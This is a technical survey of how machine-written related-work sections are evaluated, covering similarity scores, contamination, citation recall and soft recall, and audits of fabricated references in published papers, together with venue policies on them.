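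PRIMERA leads because it copies more, with about 92% of the word pairs in its sections coming straight from the source texts, compared with 52% for GPT-4o-mini and 65% for the published sections. Docekal and colleagues also gave the two models extracts in place of abstracts. The extracts contained the sentences most like the published text, so a system that copied them would score well. PRIMERA's ROUGE-1 rose from 35 to 42, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from 33 to 35. However, the share of PRIMERA's statements that an LLM judge marked as true fell from 69% to 65%.

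ROUGE also fails to separate strong systems from very simple ones. TextRank, a method from 2004 that copies the most central sentences of each document, scored 31 on ROUGE-1 and 6 on ROUGE-2 when given only abstracts. GPT-4o-mini scored 33 and 5.

### Testing the scores against human labels

Docekal and colleagues also tested the measures directly. Using readers' labels for 408 statements from 120 sections, they calculated the share of true statements in each section. They then compared the ranking of sections by that share with the ranking by each automatic score, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. ROUGE and BERTScore did poorly, with lower correlations than on LongEval, an older set of human-rated summaries of biomedical papers. The team concluded that reference-based measures are inadequate for this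 task.

This test uses ROUGE to detect errors, but ROUGE was designed to measure whether a summary has the right content, and a section can have the right content and still contain errors. The human scores are also rough because each section has only three or four labelled statements, and this lowers every correlation.

Şahinuç, Kuznetsov and colleagues ran a fairer test, checking whether ROUGE tracks content. They had GPT-3.5 break 30 published paragraphs, each about a single cited paper, into basic facts, and people corrected the list. Annotators then checked how many of these facts appeared in paragraphs written by two language models. ROUGE scores correlated at 0.10 with the annotators' results, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. BERTScore reached 0.25, and BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human ratings, reached 0.29. Even 0.29 accounts for only about 8%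 of the variation in fact coverage. The study is small and the team calls it exploratory, but the test favored ROUGE, since the facts came from the same published text that ROUGE uses for comparison.

### What the scores can still do

Similarity scores seem more useful for comparing versions of one system. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4 a plan with the number of sentences and words to write and the lines on which to cite each paper. With the plan, ROUGE-1 rose from 33 to 37. Six people with research experience also compared the outputs. Where they agreed, they ranked the planned version first 37 times and the unplanned one 30 times, with ties allowed. They found invented content in 6 of the planned drafts and 16 of the others. For Llama 2, ROUGE and the human judges also favoured the planned version. But the plans came from the published sections, so part of the rise in ROUGE comes from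 matching the length and layout of the text used for scoring.

An extremely high score can also be a sign of a leak. *GRASP* (Haoming Li and Jessica Ouyang, 2026) describes a system that plans a section as a graph of ideas from the cited papers, and tests it on part of Docekal and colleagues' collection. Li and Ouyang report ROUGE and BERTScore, though they concede that both agree poorly with human judgement of scientific text. Their system's ROUGE-2 recall is 0.97, which would mean that its drafts contain nearly every pair of adjacent words in the published sections. All but one of the systems they compare it with have about the same recall, including GPT-5-mini with no special guidance.

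These figures are very hard to believe. The system's $F_1$ on ROUGE-2 is 77 out of 100, while the greedy oracle, which uses the published text to make its selections, reached 26 on the full test set. In an example in the paper, the published section has about 380 words and the system's draft about 170, so the draft could contain at most 45% of the published word pairs even if every word were copied. Either the systems had access to the published text or the scoring went wrong, and in both cases the scores don't show which system writes better.

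### Is the published version a fair standard?

The argument against comparing a generated text with the published one is that many other texts would also be acceptable. Şahinuç and colleagues (2025) add that an incorrect text can share the wording of a correct one, as the false sentence about Dunn does.

*Systematic Task Exploration with LLMs* shows how much wording can differ between writers. Three people with a background in language processing used the abstracts of the citing and cited papers to write their own versions of 30 published paragraphs, without seeing the originals. Their versions had an average ROUGE-L of 14 out of 100 against the published text, and 16 when they also received a short statement of why the paper was cited and an example sentence from another paper that cites it. The best trained models in *CiteBench* scored between 14 and 17 on similar tasks, so people did no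 better by this measure than models from 2022.

Some of the difference between the human versions comes from missing information. The three writers were not the authors and did not have the full papers, and they wrote short, vague paragraphs when an abstract was uninformative. Funkquist and colleagues likewise found published passages that nobody could have written from the material given to the systems. If Dunn's abstract leaves out the three species, a system that is given only abstracts will lose points for a detail that was not in its input.

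One argument for this comparison is that an expert wrote the published section for exactly this purpose. Its authors know what their paper contributes better than any outside reader. The section has often passed peer review, and *DeepScholar-Bench* uses only papers marked as accepted at a conference to make this more likely. Such sections also exist for tens of thousands of papers, so one author's odd choices should average out. On this view, a system whose output is closer to the published sections over thousands of papers is probably doing something right.

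Averaging over many papers cancels errors only if they are random. PRIMERA's lead over GPT-4o-mini held across a test set of about 1,900 papers because copying from well-chosen extracts raises ROUGE on nearly every paper. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of that bias.

The writers' expertise is a better reason to use the published text as a reference, but it supports comparing content more than comparing wording. Experts' statements can also be hard to check. Docekal and colleagues could not verify 23 published statements. Seven of these lacked a citation and ten had no basis in the available sources, though some of those ten may be true, since experts know things that are not in the papers they cite. When an LLM judge saw only the greedy oracle's extracts, the share of published statements it could not verify rose from 19% to 45%. The team suspects that human authors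 combine information from all over a paper, so no single passage confirms what they write.

The text used for scoring sometimes differs from the published text. *GRASP* removed every sentence whose cited papers were all missing from the collection, which was almost 18% of the sentences with citations. The section in its printed example lost three sentences.

A compromise is to compare facts instead of words. *DeepScholar-Bench* has a language model extract the essential facts from the published section and check how many of them appear in the draft. The best commercial system it tested in 2025, OpenAI's DeepResearch, covered 39%. This method allows for paraphrase, but it still judges the draft by the published section's selection of facts. If the bird paper mentions Brandt's collection, a draft that describes an equally good collection instead is marked as missing a fact. A person who knows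 the field could first remove such optional facts from the list, which would make it a reasonable test of coverage. That would take some of the expert time that automatic scores were supposed to save.

### Papers that the model has already read

If the published section was in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, the model might reproduce parts of it from memory. This would raise its similarity score even if the model is no better at writing about unfamiliar work.

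Agarwal and colleagues proposed a remedy that a tester can repeat for every new model. The tester collects the most recent month's papers from the preprint server arXiv, which are too new for the model to have trained on, and uses their related-work sections for scoring. If the system has to find its own sources, it searches only papers published before the target paper. The team built two such sets using papers from August and December 2023, starting with 1,000 papers each, and used the August set to test writing.

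Scores were lower on the new papers. GPT-4's ROUGE-1 was 33 on an older public dataset and 29 on the August papers. The team read the drop as evidence that the older dataset was in the models' training data, that the newer papers differ in kind, or both. They did not run the simple sentence-copying methods on the new papers, which would have helped separate the two explanations. Those methods do not draw on memorized papers, so an equal drop in their scores would have meant that the papers themselves were the cause.

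The results for Llama 2 are weak evidence of contamination. Its three sizes lost 1.4, 2.7 and 5.1 points, with the largest model losing most. Larger models generally memorise more, so contamination would produce this pattern, but larger models also had higher scores to lose. The order of the systems was similar on both sets, so contamination may affect scores more than rankings.

Docekal and colleagues accept that the language models may have been trained on the papers in their collection, which date from 2023 or earlier. Such contamination cannot explain PRIMERA's lead in ROUGE, because memorised text would have raised GPT-4o-mini's score. GPT-4o-mini's ROUGE-2 of 6 suggests that it was not reproducing the published sections.

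*DeepScholar-Bench* follows a similar plan. Its first set has 63 papers from April to June 2025, after the release of the main open model it tested. It includes only papers in their first posted version, since a revised paper may have been online in an earlier form for months. A later set from November 2025 has 200 papers. Testers have to keep collecting papers as new models appear, and they must rerun all the older systems on each new set to compare them with newer ones. This removes much of the convenience that made ROUGE popular.

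Another drawback of using recent papers as standards is that their authors may have written them with a language model. The related-work section of Agarwal and colleagues' own paper includes a paragraph labelled as written entirely by GPT-4. If a tester scored drafts by their similarity to that section, a draft by GPT-4 would earn points partly for sounding like GPT-4.

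## Overlap with the authors' citations

A draft can share few words with the published section and still cite the same papers. Testers who care mainly about coverage can therefore compare the two lists of citations instead of the wording. This comparison also reveals omissions, which readers rarely notice.

### Precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of the draft's citations that the authors also cited. Citation recall is the share of the authors' citations that the draft recovers. If $C_g$ is the set of papers that the generated draft cites and $C_r$ the set that the authors cite, then

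$$P = \frac{|C_g \cap C_r|}{|C_g|}, \qquad R = \frac{|C_g \cap C_r|}{|C_r|}$$

Suppose the authors cite 25 papers, the system cites 40, and 4 papers are on both lists. Precision is 4/40, or 0.10, and recall is 4/25, or 0.16. A system can raise its recall by citing more papers, or its precision by citing only a few safe ones, so a tester needs both figures.

Both formulas give every paper the same weight. A draft of the bird section that omits Brandt's recordings has a recall of 0.8, and so does one that omits Dunn's filter. Omitting Dunn is worse because readers would not learn about the closest competing work, whereas the authors could have cited another collection in place of Brandt's.

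Xie and colleagues used both measures in RWGBench. From a collection of 40,108 computer-science papers, they kept those with 10 to 50 related-work citations that their software could extract reliably. They then took 100 of these that had been accepted at the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. On average, 98% of a test paper's citations are in the search corpus of 1.09 million papers. RWGBench scores systems only on the citations in the corpus, so systems are never penalised for missing a paper they could not have found. Across the full collection, the corpus holds only 58% of an average section's citations, partly because arXiv does not carry papers from every venue. The test set therefore probably favours topics whose literature is mostly on arXiv.

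The team tested four language models with every combination of four writing methods and three sources of papers, and once each with no papers, for a total of 52 configurations. The first source was keyword search. The second was dense retrieval, which turns texts into lists of numbers and returns the papers whose numbers are closest to the target paper's. The third was the oracle setting, in which the model receives the authors' own reference list. With most methods, the model saw the titles and abstracts of the 50 best search results and could cite only those.

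OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the four models, with results close to the worked example above. With dense retrieval and a standard prompt, it cited about 40 papers per section, and about four of them were also on the authors' list.

| Writing method (GPT-5.5) | Precision, dense retrieval | Recall, dense retrieval | Recall, oracle setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.104 | 0.175 | 0.971 |
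| Prompt that stresses evidence | 0.148 | 0.109 | 0.768 |
| Prompt that stresses the target paper | 0.156 | 0.091 | 0.652 |
| Plan, search several times, revise | 0.115 | 0.178 | 0.884 |

### Finding papers and using them

Nearly all the papers that the authors cited and the model missed were absent from the search results. With dense retrieval, the 50 results contained on average 18.2% of the papers the authors cited, and GPT-5.5 with the standard prompt cited 17.5%. In the oracle setting, where the team supplied the right papers, the same model with the same prompt cited 97% of them.

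High recall in the oracle setting shows only that the model cited most of the papers it received. Precision there is 1 by construction, because the model has no other papers to cite. A model could get perfect precision and recall by naming all 25 papers in one sentence, and GPT-5.5's oracle sections still scored well below the published ones for claim support and structure.

The four configurations without any papers all scored zero for precision and recall because RWGBench identifies a citation by its number in the supplied list. A model without a list cannot earn credit even if it names the right papers from memory, so the zeros are not evidence about what the models know.

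Earlier searches did even worse than RWGBench's. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model turn each target paper's abstract into search terms, and at best the top 100 results contained just under 10% of the papers the authors had cited. They attribute this to the varied ways authors choose sources and to how little information an abstract gives about the rest of the paper. Because so few cited papers turned up, they also report normalised recall, which divides by the number of cited papers the search found instead of the total number cited. If the search finds 4 of 25 cited papers and ranks 3 of them in its top ten, normalised recall at ten is 0.75, while ordinary recall is 0.12. Normalised recall therefore measures only how well the search ranks the cited papers it finds, not how many it finds.

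Following references works much better than searching by keyword. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, started from search results for 250 computer-science papers, then added the papers those results cited, and so on for up to three steps. A program then ranked all the candidates by similarity to the target paper.

| Length of the ranked list | Recall | Precision |
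|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% | 1.9% |

With 10,000 candidates, recall passed 80%. So a search can retrieve most of the papers the authors cited, but a system still has to pick a few dozen out of thousands. Similarity is a poor guide for this. The bird team took its method from Evans, but a search for papers like theirs would rank hers low because she works on human speech.

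Recall figures mean little unless the reader knows the length of the list and the size of the collection. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reuses 63 papers from *DeepScholar-Bench* but searches a closed collection of 1,062 documents, which contains every paper on the reference lists. RWGBench has about a thousand times as many papers that a system could confuse with the right ones, so recall on the two is not comparable.

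### Partial credit for similar papers

Xie and colleagues accept that different papers can often do the same job in a section, so they also report soft recall, which gives credit for a substitute. An entailment model compares the title and abstract of each paper on the authors' list with those of every paper in the draft. It estimates the probabilities that the draft's paper $g$ entails (supports), is neutral towards, or contradicts the authors' paper $r$. The score for the pair is

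$$s(g,r) = P(\text{entailment}) + 0.5\,P(\text{neutral})$$

Each paper the authors cited gets the score of its best match in the draft, and the section's soft recall is the average of these scores.

Soft recall gives half credit for neutral pairs, even though neutral is the correct label for two unrelated texts. If the entailment model works properly, a section about birds that cites only papers on bread baking should have a soft recall of about 0.5 and an exact recall of 0. Citing more papers can also raise soft recall and never lowers it, because only the best match counts. GPT-5.5's four dense-retrieval set-ups had soft recalls between 0.80 and 0.88, and the two that cited the fewest papers had the lowest scores.

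Xie and colleagues highlight GPT-5.5's section for *DRESSing Up LLM*, which had an exact recall of 0.000 and a soft recall of 0.984. They conclude that the draft cited papers on the right topic, but not the ones the authors chose. Either the authors' list was one narrow selection among many good ones, or soft recall is a lenient measure.

The formula suggests that the metric is lenient. For soft recall to reach 0.984, the probability of entailment must average at least 0.968 across the authors' papers. Taken literally, this means that nearly every abstract on the authors' list follows from the abstract of some other paper. One abstract hardly ever implies another, so the high probabilities probably reflect shared topics. The draft may still have cited good substitutes, but weak papers from the same field could have scored as high.

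In the team's human study, six graduate students compared pairs of sections. In 13 of 17 decisive comparisons, most of them found the section with the higher soft recall more useful. Chance alone would produce a result that good only about one time in forty, so the score does carry some information about usefulness. But the study doesn't settle the question, because the students did not judge whether each substitute could stand in for the paper it replaced. A specialist could do that for the *DRESSing Up LLM* section in an afternoon. An easier test would be to score each draft against the reference list of a different target paper. If soft recall stayed near 0.8, the measure would be of little use.

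### Counting only the essential references

*DeepScholar-Bench* leaves replaceable references out of the count. Each task comes from the related-work section of a recent paper. The system receives the paper's abstract, searches arXiv for earlier work and writes the section. A language model labels each reference in the published section as essential or as one the authors could have dropped or replaced. Reference coverage is the share of the essential references that the draft cites. In the first set of 63 papers, the published sections average 23 references, of which about 11 are both essential and on arXiv.

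The best system in the benchmark's main results, OpenAI's DeepResearch, had a reference coverage of 0.187, or about two papers in eleven. Two other measures describe the sources that a system does cite:

- **Relevance rate** is the average grade that an LLM judge gives the sources, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DeepResearch scored 0.629 and the published sections 0.585.
- **Document importance** is the median citation count of the draft's sources divided by that of the published section's sources, with a maximum of 1. DeepResearch scored 0.124 and every other system less than 0.03.

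The systems therefore found papers on the right topic but missed most of the ones that the labels marked as essential.

The document importance score looks unreliable. A search agent using OpenAI's o3 scored 0.026 on the first set and 0.763 on the set from November 2025, while its reference coverage fell from 0.165 to 0.078. The later set covers more than 75 subject areas, including physics, biology and economics, where citation habits differ from those in computer science. But a thirtyfold change still suggests that the score depends more on the papers in the set than on the system.

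The November set also has the benchmark's latest scores, with reference coverage ranging from 0.034 to 0.087 for the four systems tested. All four used models from early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what systems can do now. The coverage scores also changed for reasons unrelated to the systems. On Guestrin Lab's *DeepScholar-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), last updated that August, DeepResearch has a coverage of 0.228, compared with 0.187 in the revised paper. The other five systems on the leaderboard also have lower coverage in the paper, but their scores for organisation and relevance are identical. The team probably changed which references count as essential. The order of the top four systems stayed the same, so the ranking is safer to use than the numbers.

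The team compared the model's labels with more than 130 labels from doctoral students in computer science, and the two agreed 65.9% of the time. The students called half of the references important and the model about a third, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa is about 0.32.

| | Model: essential | Model: not essential |
|---|---|---|
| **Students: important** | 25.7% | 24.2% |
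| **Students: not important** | 9.8% | 40.2% |

The team finds the 9.8% reassuring because it means that the benchmark rarely penalises a system for missing an optional paper. But those cases make up 28% of the references that the model called essential, and the model also missed nearly half of those that the students thought important. A separate check by the team found 82% agreement, which would make the labels considerably better. Until someone explains the difference, a coverage of 0.187 is best treated as rough.

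### Habits of authors and habits of models

A deeper objection is that the authors' list is a poor standard, because authors miss papers, cite what they already know and cite their friends. Sahu and colleagues tested this by having an LLM judge grade how relevant each reference was to the paper that cited it, from 0 to 5. The judge gave a 3 or higher to 51% of the authors' references, compared with 86% to 88% for the best automatic lists of the same length.

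These figures make the authors' citations look worse than they are. Sahu and colleagues graded references from the whole paper, not only from the related-work section, and many of the low grades went to tools such as the Adam optimiser, the PyTorch library and the ImageNet image collection. Authors have to credit these, usually in their methods sections. The automatic lists also had an advantage because the programs ranked papers by their similarity to the target paper, which is close to what the judge was grading. The judge had the full text of the citing paper, but it was asked how closely the two papers matched in topic, method and aims, not what each citation was for. It might therefore give Evans's speech paper a low grade, although the bird paper could not explain its method without it. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the context of each citation and had not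 yet checked the grades against human ones.

Their evidence on self-citation is firmer. Papers that shared an author with the citing paper made up 5.1% of the authors' references and about 2% of those on the best automatic lists. Adding papers by the authors' past collaborators brings the figures to about 12% and 7%. Authors do favor their own and their collaborators' work, but this accounts for at most five points of the roughly 35-point gap in relevance. The authors' own papers also got slightly higher relevance grades than the rest of their references, so self-citation does not seem to fill lists with irrelevant work. Other citation habits are harder to defend. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), a study of paper recommendations by language models, cites several earlier findings that researchers under-cite work by women.

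Language models have citation habits too, and the best documented is a preference for highly cited papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed each citing sentence from 1,746 language-processing papers and had six models write a replacement and name the papers to cite. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the authors chose, were older, and were less often by people close to the authors in the co-authorship network. The comparison leaves out references that the team could not match to a database record, including fabricated ones, and the models had many more unmatched references than the authors did. Highly cited papers may be easier to match, which could inflate the gap. But *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a similar result, with median citation counts between 359 and 1,132 for the real papers that models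 suggested, in fields where the median is 50 to 100. The evidence on age is mixed, since *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes experiments in which models favoured recent papers.

Models' preference for famous papers does the most harm when a section has to show how a paper differs from earlier work. Liu and colleagues found that authors cite newer and less famous papers when they disagree with a work or compare their own with it. These papers had about 322 citations, compared with 670 for papers cited only as background. The models' bias towards popular work was stronger for such contrasting citations. In the bird section, a model would be likely to replace Dunn's filter with a better-known paper.

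Different models also tend to cite the same papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from three companies on 120 real papers about one machine-learning topic, with the true authors, dates and citation counts hidden. For each of 120 short reviews and position pieces, a model saw 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and could cite at most ten. The models favoured largely the same papers. The most-cited tenth received 23% to 30% of all citations, against 15.6% if a model had chosen at random.

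Eight experts did the same task for 53 of the pieces, and their choices were about as evenly spread as random ones. If experts choose this independently, two of them picking ten papers from the same 30 would share about three, and each would have a recall of 0.33 against the other. The scores of today's systems would then look better. But the evidence is weak, because one expert did 41 of the 53 pieces and the task had no target paper. A real target paper should narrow the choice, since anyone competent writing the bird paper would have to cite Dunn.

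These findings affect precision more than recall. Precision counts every good paper that the authors overlooked as an error, so a system loses points for searching more widely than they did. No system should be expected to reach a recall of 1, but recall is still useful for comparing systems that search the same corpus and cite about the same number of papers. Differences in authors' habits partly cancel out over a hundred papers, but models' shared bias toward well-known work does not, and low recall against the authors' lists is one of the few ways to detect it.

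For the same reason, an LLM judge that grades relevance can't replace the authors' lists. If the judge shares the preferences of the model that wrote the draft, it may approve of the same papers and overlook the same gaps. The agreement that Alemohammad and colleagues found among models from different companies makes this a reasonable worry, though they did not test models as judges.

### Other standards for coverage

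The most direct improvement would be to ask the target paper's authors which references a good section must have. The doctoral students who checked *DeepScholar-Bench* did something similar for papers they knew, so the job is manageable. Authors could also name acceptable substitutes. The bird team might require Costa and Dunn but accept any large collection of forest recordings in place of Brandt's and any of several speech papers in place of Evans's. A draft would then lose points for omitting Dunn but not for choosing a different collection. Authors still cannot list important papers they have never heard of, so an outside specialist would have to add those.

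Another option is to count points of content instead of papers, as *DeepScholar-Bench* does with the key facts of the published section. When its developers gave their own pipeline, running GPT-4.1 and Claude, every essential reference, the share of key facts in the draft rose from 31% to 53%. The draft still left out almost half of the key facts, an omission that comparing citations would not reveal.

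Key facts from a published section still reflect one team's choices. ScholarQA-CS2, a test for systems that write reports with citations, uses a rubric of points that a good answer should cover. According to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), its coverage score leaves out things like structure and formatting, and experts compared the rubrics with versions written by people and by language models. For the bird paper, a rubric might require the draft to report that accuracy falls in cities and that one earlier remedy recovers part of the loss. Such a rubric would also catch a draft that cites Dunn in a list of six papers without mentioning the filter, which would count as a success under citation recall. But a system could earn the point by citing any source, even an invented one, so a tester using a rubric has to check the citations separately.

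## Whether the cited works exist

Citation precision counts both invented references and real papers that the original paper did not cite as misses. A tester can tell them apart by looking up every reference in a bibliographic database such as Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or Crossref.

### How a lookup works

A program splits the reference into fields, searches the database for the title, and compares the closest record with the reference. A rule then says how much has to match. Suppose a model writing the bird section produces this reference, and the database holds this record:

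| | Model's reference | Database record |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Filtering traffic noise from urban bird recordings before recognition | Filtering traffic noise from city bird recordings before recognition |
| Authors | Dunn, Marsh, Lee | Dunn, Okafor, Reyes |
| Year | 2023 | 2023 |
| Venue | A journal | A preprint server |

The difference in venue proves little, since Dunn could have published the preprint in a journal later. The titles differ by one word. Programs often measure such differences by edit distance, the fewest single-character changes that turn one title into the other. Turning "city" into "urban" takes five changes and the longer title has 69 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 5/69, or 0.93.

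Whether the reference counts as real depends on the rule used. Tang, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, accept a reference if its title is at least 80% correct and one other field matches. The year matches here, so they would accept it. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, send a reference to a human checker only if no recorded title matches its title with a score of at least 0.9, so no one would check this one. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count a substantial mismatch in the author list as a fabrication, so they would probably reject it.

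Published papers contain references that combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. İlter (2026) calls these references chimeric in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. One survey cited a real 2023 paper, *Self-Refine*, with its correct arXiv identifier but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A reader who followed the identifier would find a real paper and might not check the other details.

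### Errors in the lookup

A failed lookup is weak evidence that a reference was invented. Databases lack many theses, workshop papers and regional journals, and programs make errors when extracting references from papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references, and their first search left 4.9% without a match. Removing entries that were not academic works reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%, and correcting badly extracted titles reduced it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

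Errors in an automated lookup can greatly inflate the number of citations that appear not to exist. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys about language models could not be traced, but withdrew the figure in November. The program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces joined identifiers to the text after them, and it had counted fragments of tables as references. İlter repeated the audit from the surveys' source files, checked doubtful cases by hand, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%). None of the 13 was among the 939 citations flagged in the first version. The new figure is not exact either, because one person, with help from Claude, made all the judgments.

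Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five citation-checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had found 33 of these references to be faulty. The faults included wrong venues and broken identifiers as well as works that do not exist.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
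| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms matter more when fabrications are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 references are fabricated and a tool performs as RefChecker did here. It would catch about 48 of them and flag about 5,000 sound references, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. Three documents are a small sample. Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, also use a narrower definition and search the web again for unresolved cases, so their false-alarm rate should be lower, but a person still needs to confirm each flag.

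### How often models invent references

Tang and colleagues measured how often models invent references when writing from memory, using 1,105 review articles that the Annual Reviews journals published in 2023. In the first task, five models received each article's title and keywords and were asked to list the ten most relevant studies. In the second, they also received the abstract and wrote a review of about 1,000 words with ten citations. A program looked up every reference in Semantic Scholar.

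| Model | Real references, list of studies | Real references, written review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12% | 29% |

The fifth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 5% in the written reviews. Even for the best model, about 40% of references failed the check. Tang and colleagues suggest that models do better in the second task because the text they are writing constrains what they cite, but the extra information in the abstract could also explain the improvement. Three people judged 100 of the references by hand, and the program agreed with their majority verdict on 86 (kappa 0.71).

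Zhao, Wang and colleagues cite other experiments, from 2023 to 2025, in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of references. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe one in which GPT-4o wrote six reviews on mental-health disorders and fabricated nearly 20% of their 176 references. Of the genuine references, 45% contained errors, often a wrong or invalid DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper). We can infer little from these results about a 2026 model with a search tool.

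A system that can cite only numbered entries from its search results, as in Xie and colleagues' benchmark, cannot invent a paper. Systems that receive a list but write citations freely can leave out listed papers or cite others, and Şahinuç and colleagues measure both errors. The missing ratio is the share of supplied papers that the draft leaves out, which equals one minus citation recall in the oracle setting. The hallucination ratio is the share of the draft's citations that are not on the list. A bird section that cites four of the five supplied papers and one other paper scores 0.2 on both. In their tests, models left out supplied papers more often than they added others. The hallucination ratio can overstate how many papers a model invents, because a paper that is not on the list may still be real, and checking that requires looking it up.

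Invented details can also enter references after the writing is done. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the NeurIPS board suggested that authors may have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it for a formatted reference. Springer Nature's research-integrity director told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had traced such errors to a translation tool. A tester should therefore look up the references in the finished text, even if every paper the system retrieved was real.

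### Audits of published papers

Several teams have searched published papers for fabricated references. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* is by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, who work for GPTZero, a company that sells checking tools. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which also sells them. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of biomedical papers for *The Lancet*, summarised in Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

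| Audit | Papers | What counted as fabricated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from the language-processing conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–25 | No such work found, or at least two key details wrong | 20 papers in 2024, 275 in 2025 |
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Flagged by a program, confirmed by staff | 100 references in 53 papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | No such work, or author list substantially wrong | Two or more in about 1 in 20 NeurIPS 2025 papers |
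| Topaz's team | 2.47 million biomedical, January 2023 to February 2026 | Identifier does not fit, and title missing from every database searched | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | 2.5 million from four archives | Rise in unmatched titles since 2022 | Estimated 146,932 references in 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Over 4,000 from five publishers, 2025 | Hand search found no such work | At least 65 papers |

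Every audit that covers several years shows a rise in fabricated references. Topaz's team found one in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 of every 458 in 2025, and 1 of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past", but any such decline would be recent.

The audits differ on how common fabricated references are, even for the same papers. At NeurIPS 2025, Shmatko and colleagues found at least one fabricated reference in 1.1% of papers, while Russinovich and colleagues found at least two in about 5%. The gap is wider for PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that it gained 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years.

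Topaz's team probably undercounted, because they checked only the 97.1 million references (out of 125.6 million) that had an identifier, and an invented reference need not have one. They also estimated how many of their flags were right but not how many fabrications they missed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues may have overcounted, because they attribute any rise in unmatched titles since 2022 to language models. Some of that rise could have other causes, such as authors citing more new work that databases have not yet indexed. The true figure is probably between the two.

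Teams that checked flags by hand rejected many of them. Sakai and colleagues examined 2,950 flagged papers and confirmed a fabrication in 295. Only 5% of papers with a single flag had a confirmed fabrication, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Naddaf and Quill checked the 100 papers that Grounded AI's program rated most suspicious. They found that 22 cited genuine works and another 13 were unclear.

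### What venues now require

Conferences hold authors responsible for fabricated references whether or not a model produced them. ICLR treats a fabricated reference as a breach of its ethics code and rejects the paper without further review, but only after a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence. According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for checking by hand. ICLR rejected the papers with confirmed fabrications but declined to say how many.

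In 2026 ACL rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted, after a program flagged their references and senior committee members confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The authors had to resubmit through the normal process. EMNLP has arranged for GPTZero to check every reference in every submission. One unverifiable entry may get a paper rejected and bar all its authors from EMNLP 2026 and 2027. This rule is risky for people who cite obscure work. When İlter examined 326 doubtful references by hand, 19 were real works missing from the databases. EMNLP's senior committee members also review the flags, and they should catch most such cases if they search beyond the databases.

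arXiv now bans authors for a year if they submit papers with obvious signs of unchecked AI writing, such as hallucinated references or leftover chatbot instructions, as The Next Web reports. Journals are less uniform. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected.

There is no agreement on what to do about published papers that contain invented references. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), two former journal editors argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the invented works, and correct the rest. When his team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

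### What the audits say about peer review

Even peer reviewers, who are expert readers, evidently miss many fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) notes that three to five reviewers had read each of the 53 NeurIPS papers that GPTZero identified. Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

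That figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected. Grounded AI finds about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop many of them. Both results can be true if reviewers and editors reject many papers that contain fabrications but seldom correct the reference lists of those they accept. Acceptance at a good venue does not guarantee a sound reference list, so testers who compare against published sections should look up the references in those sections too.

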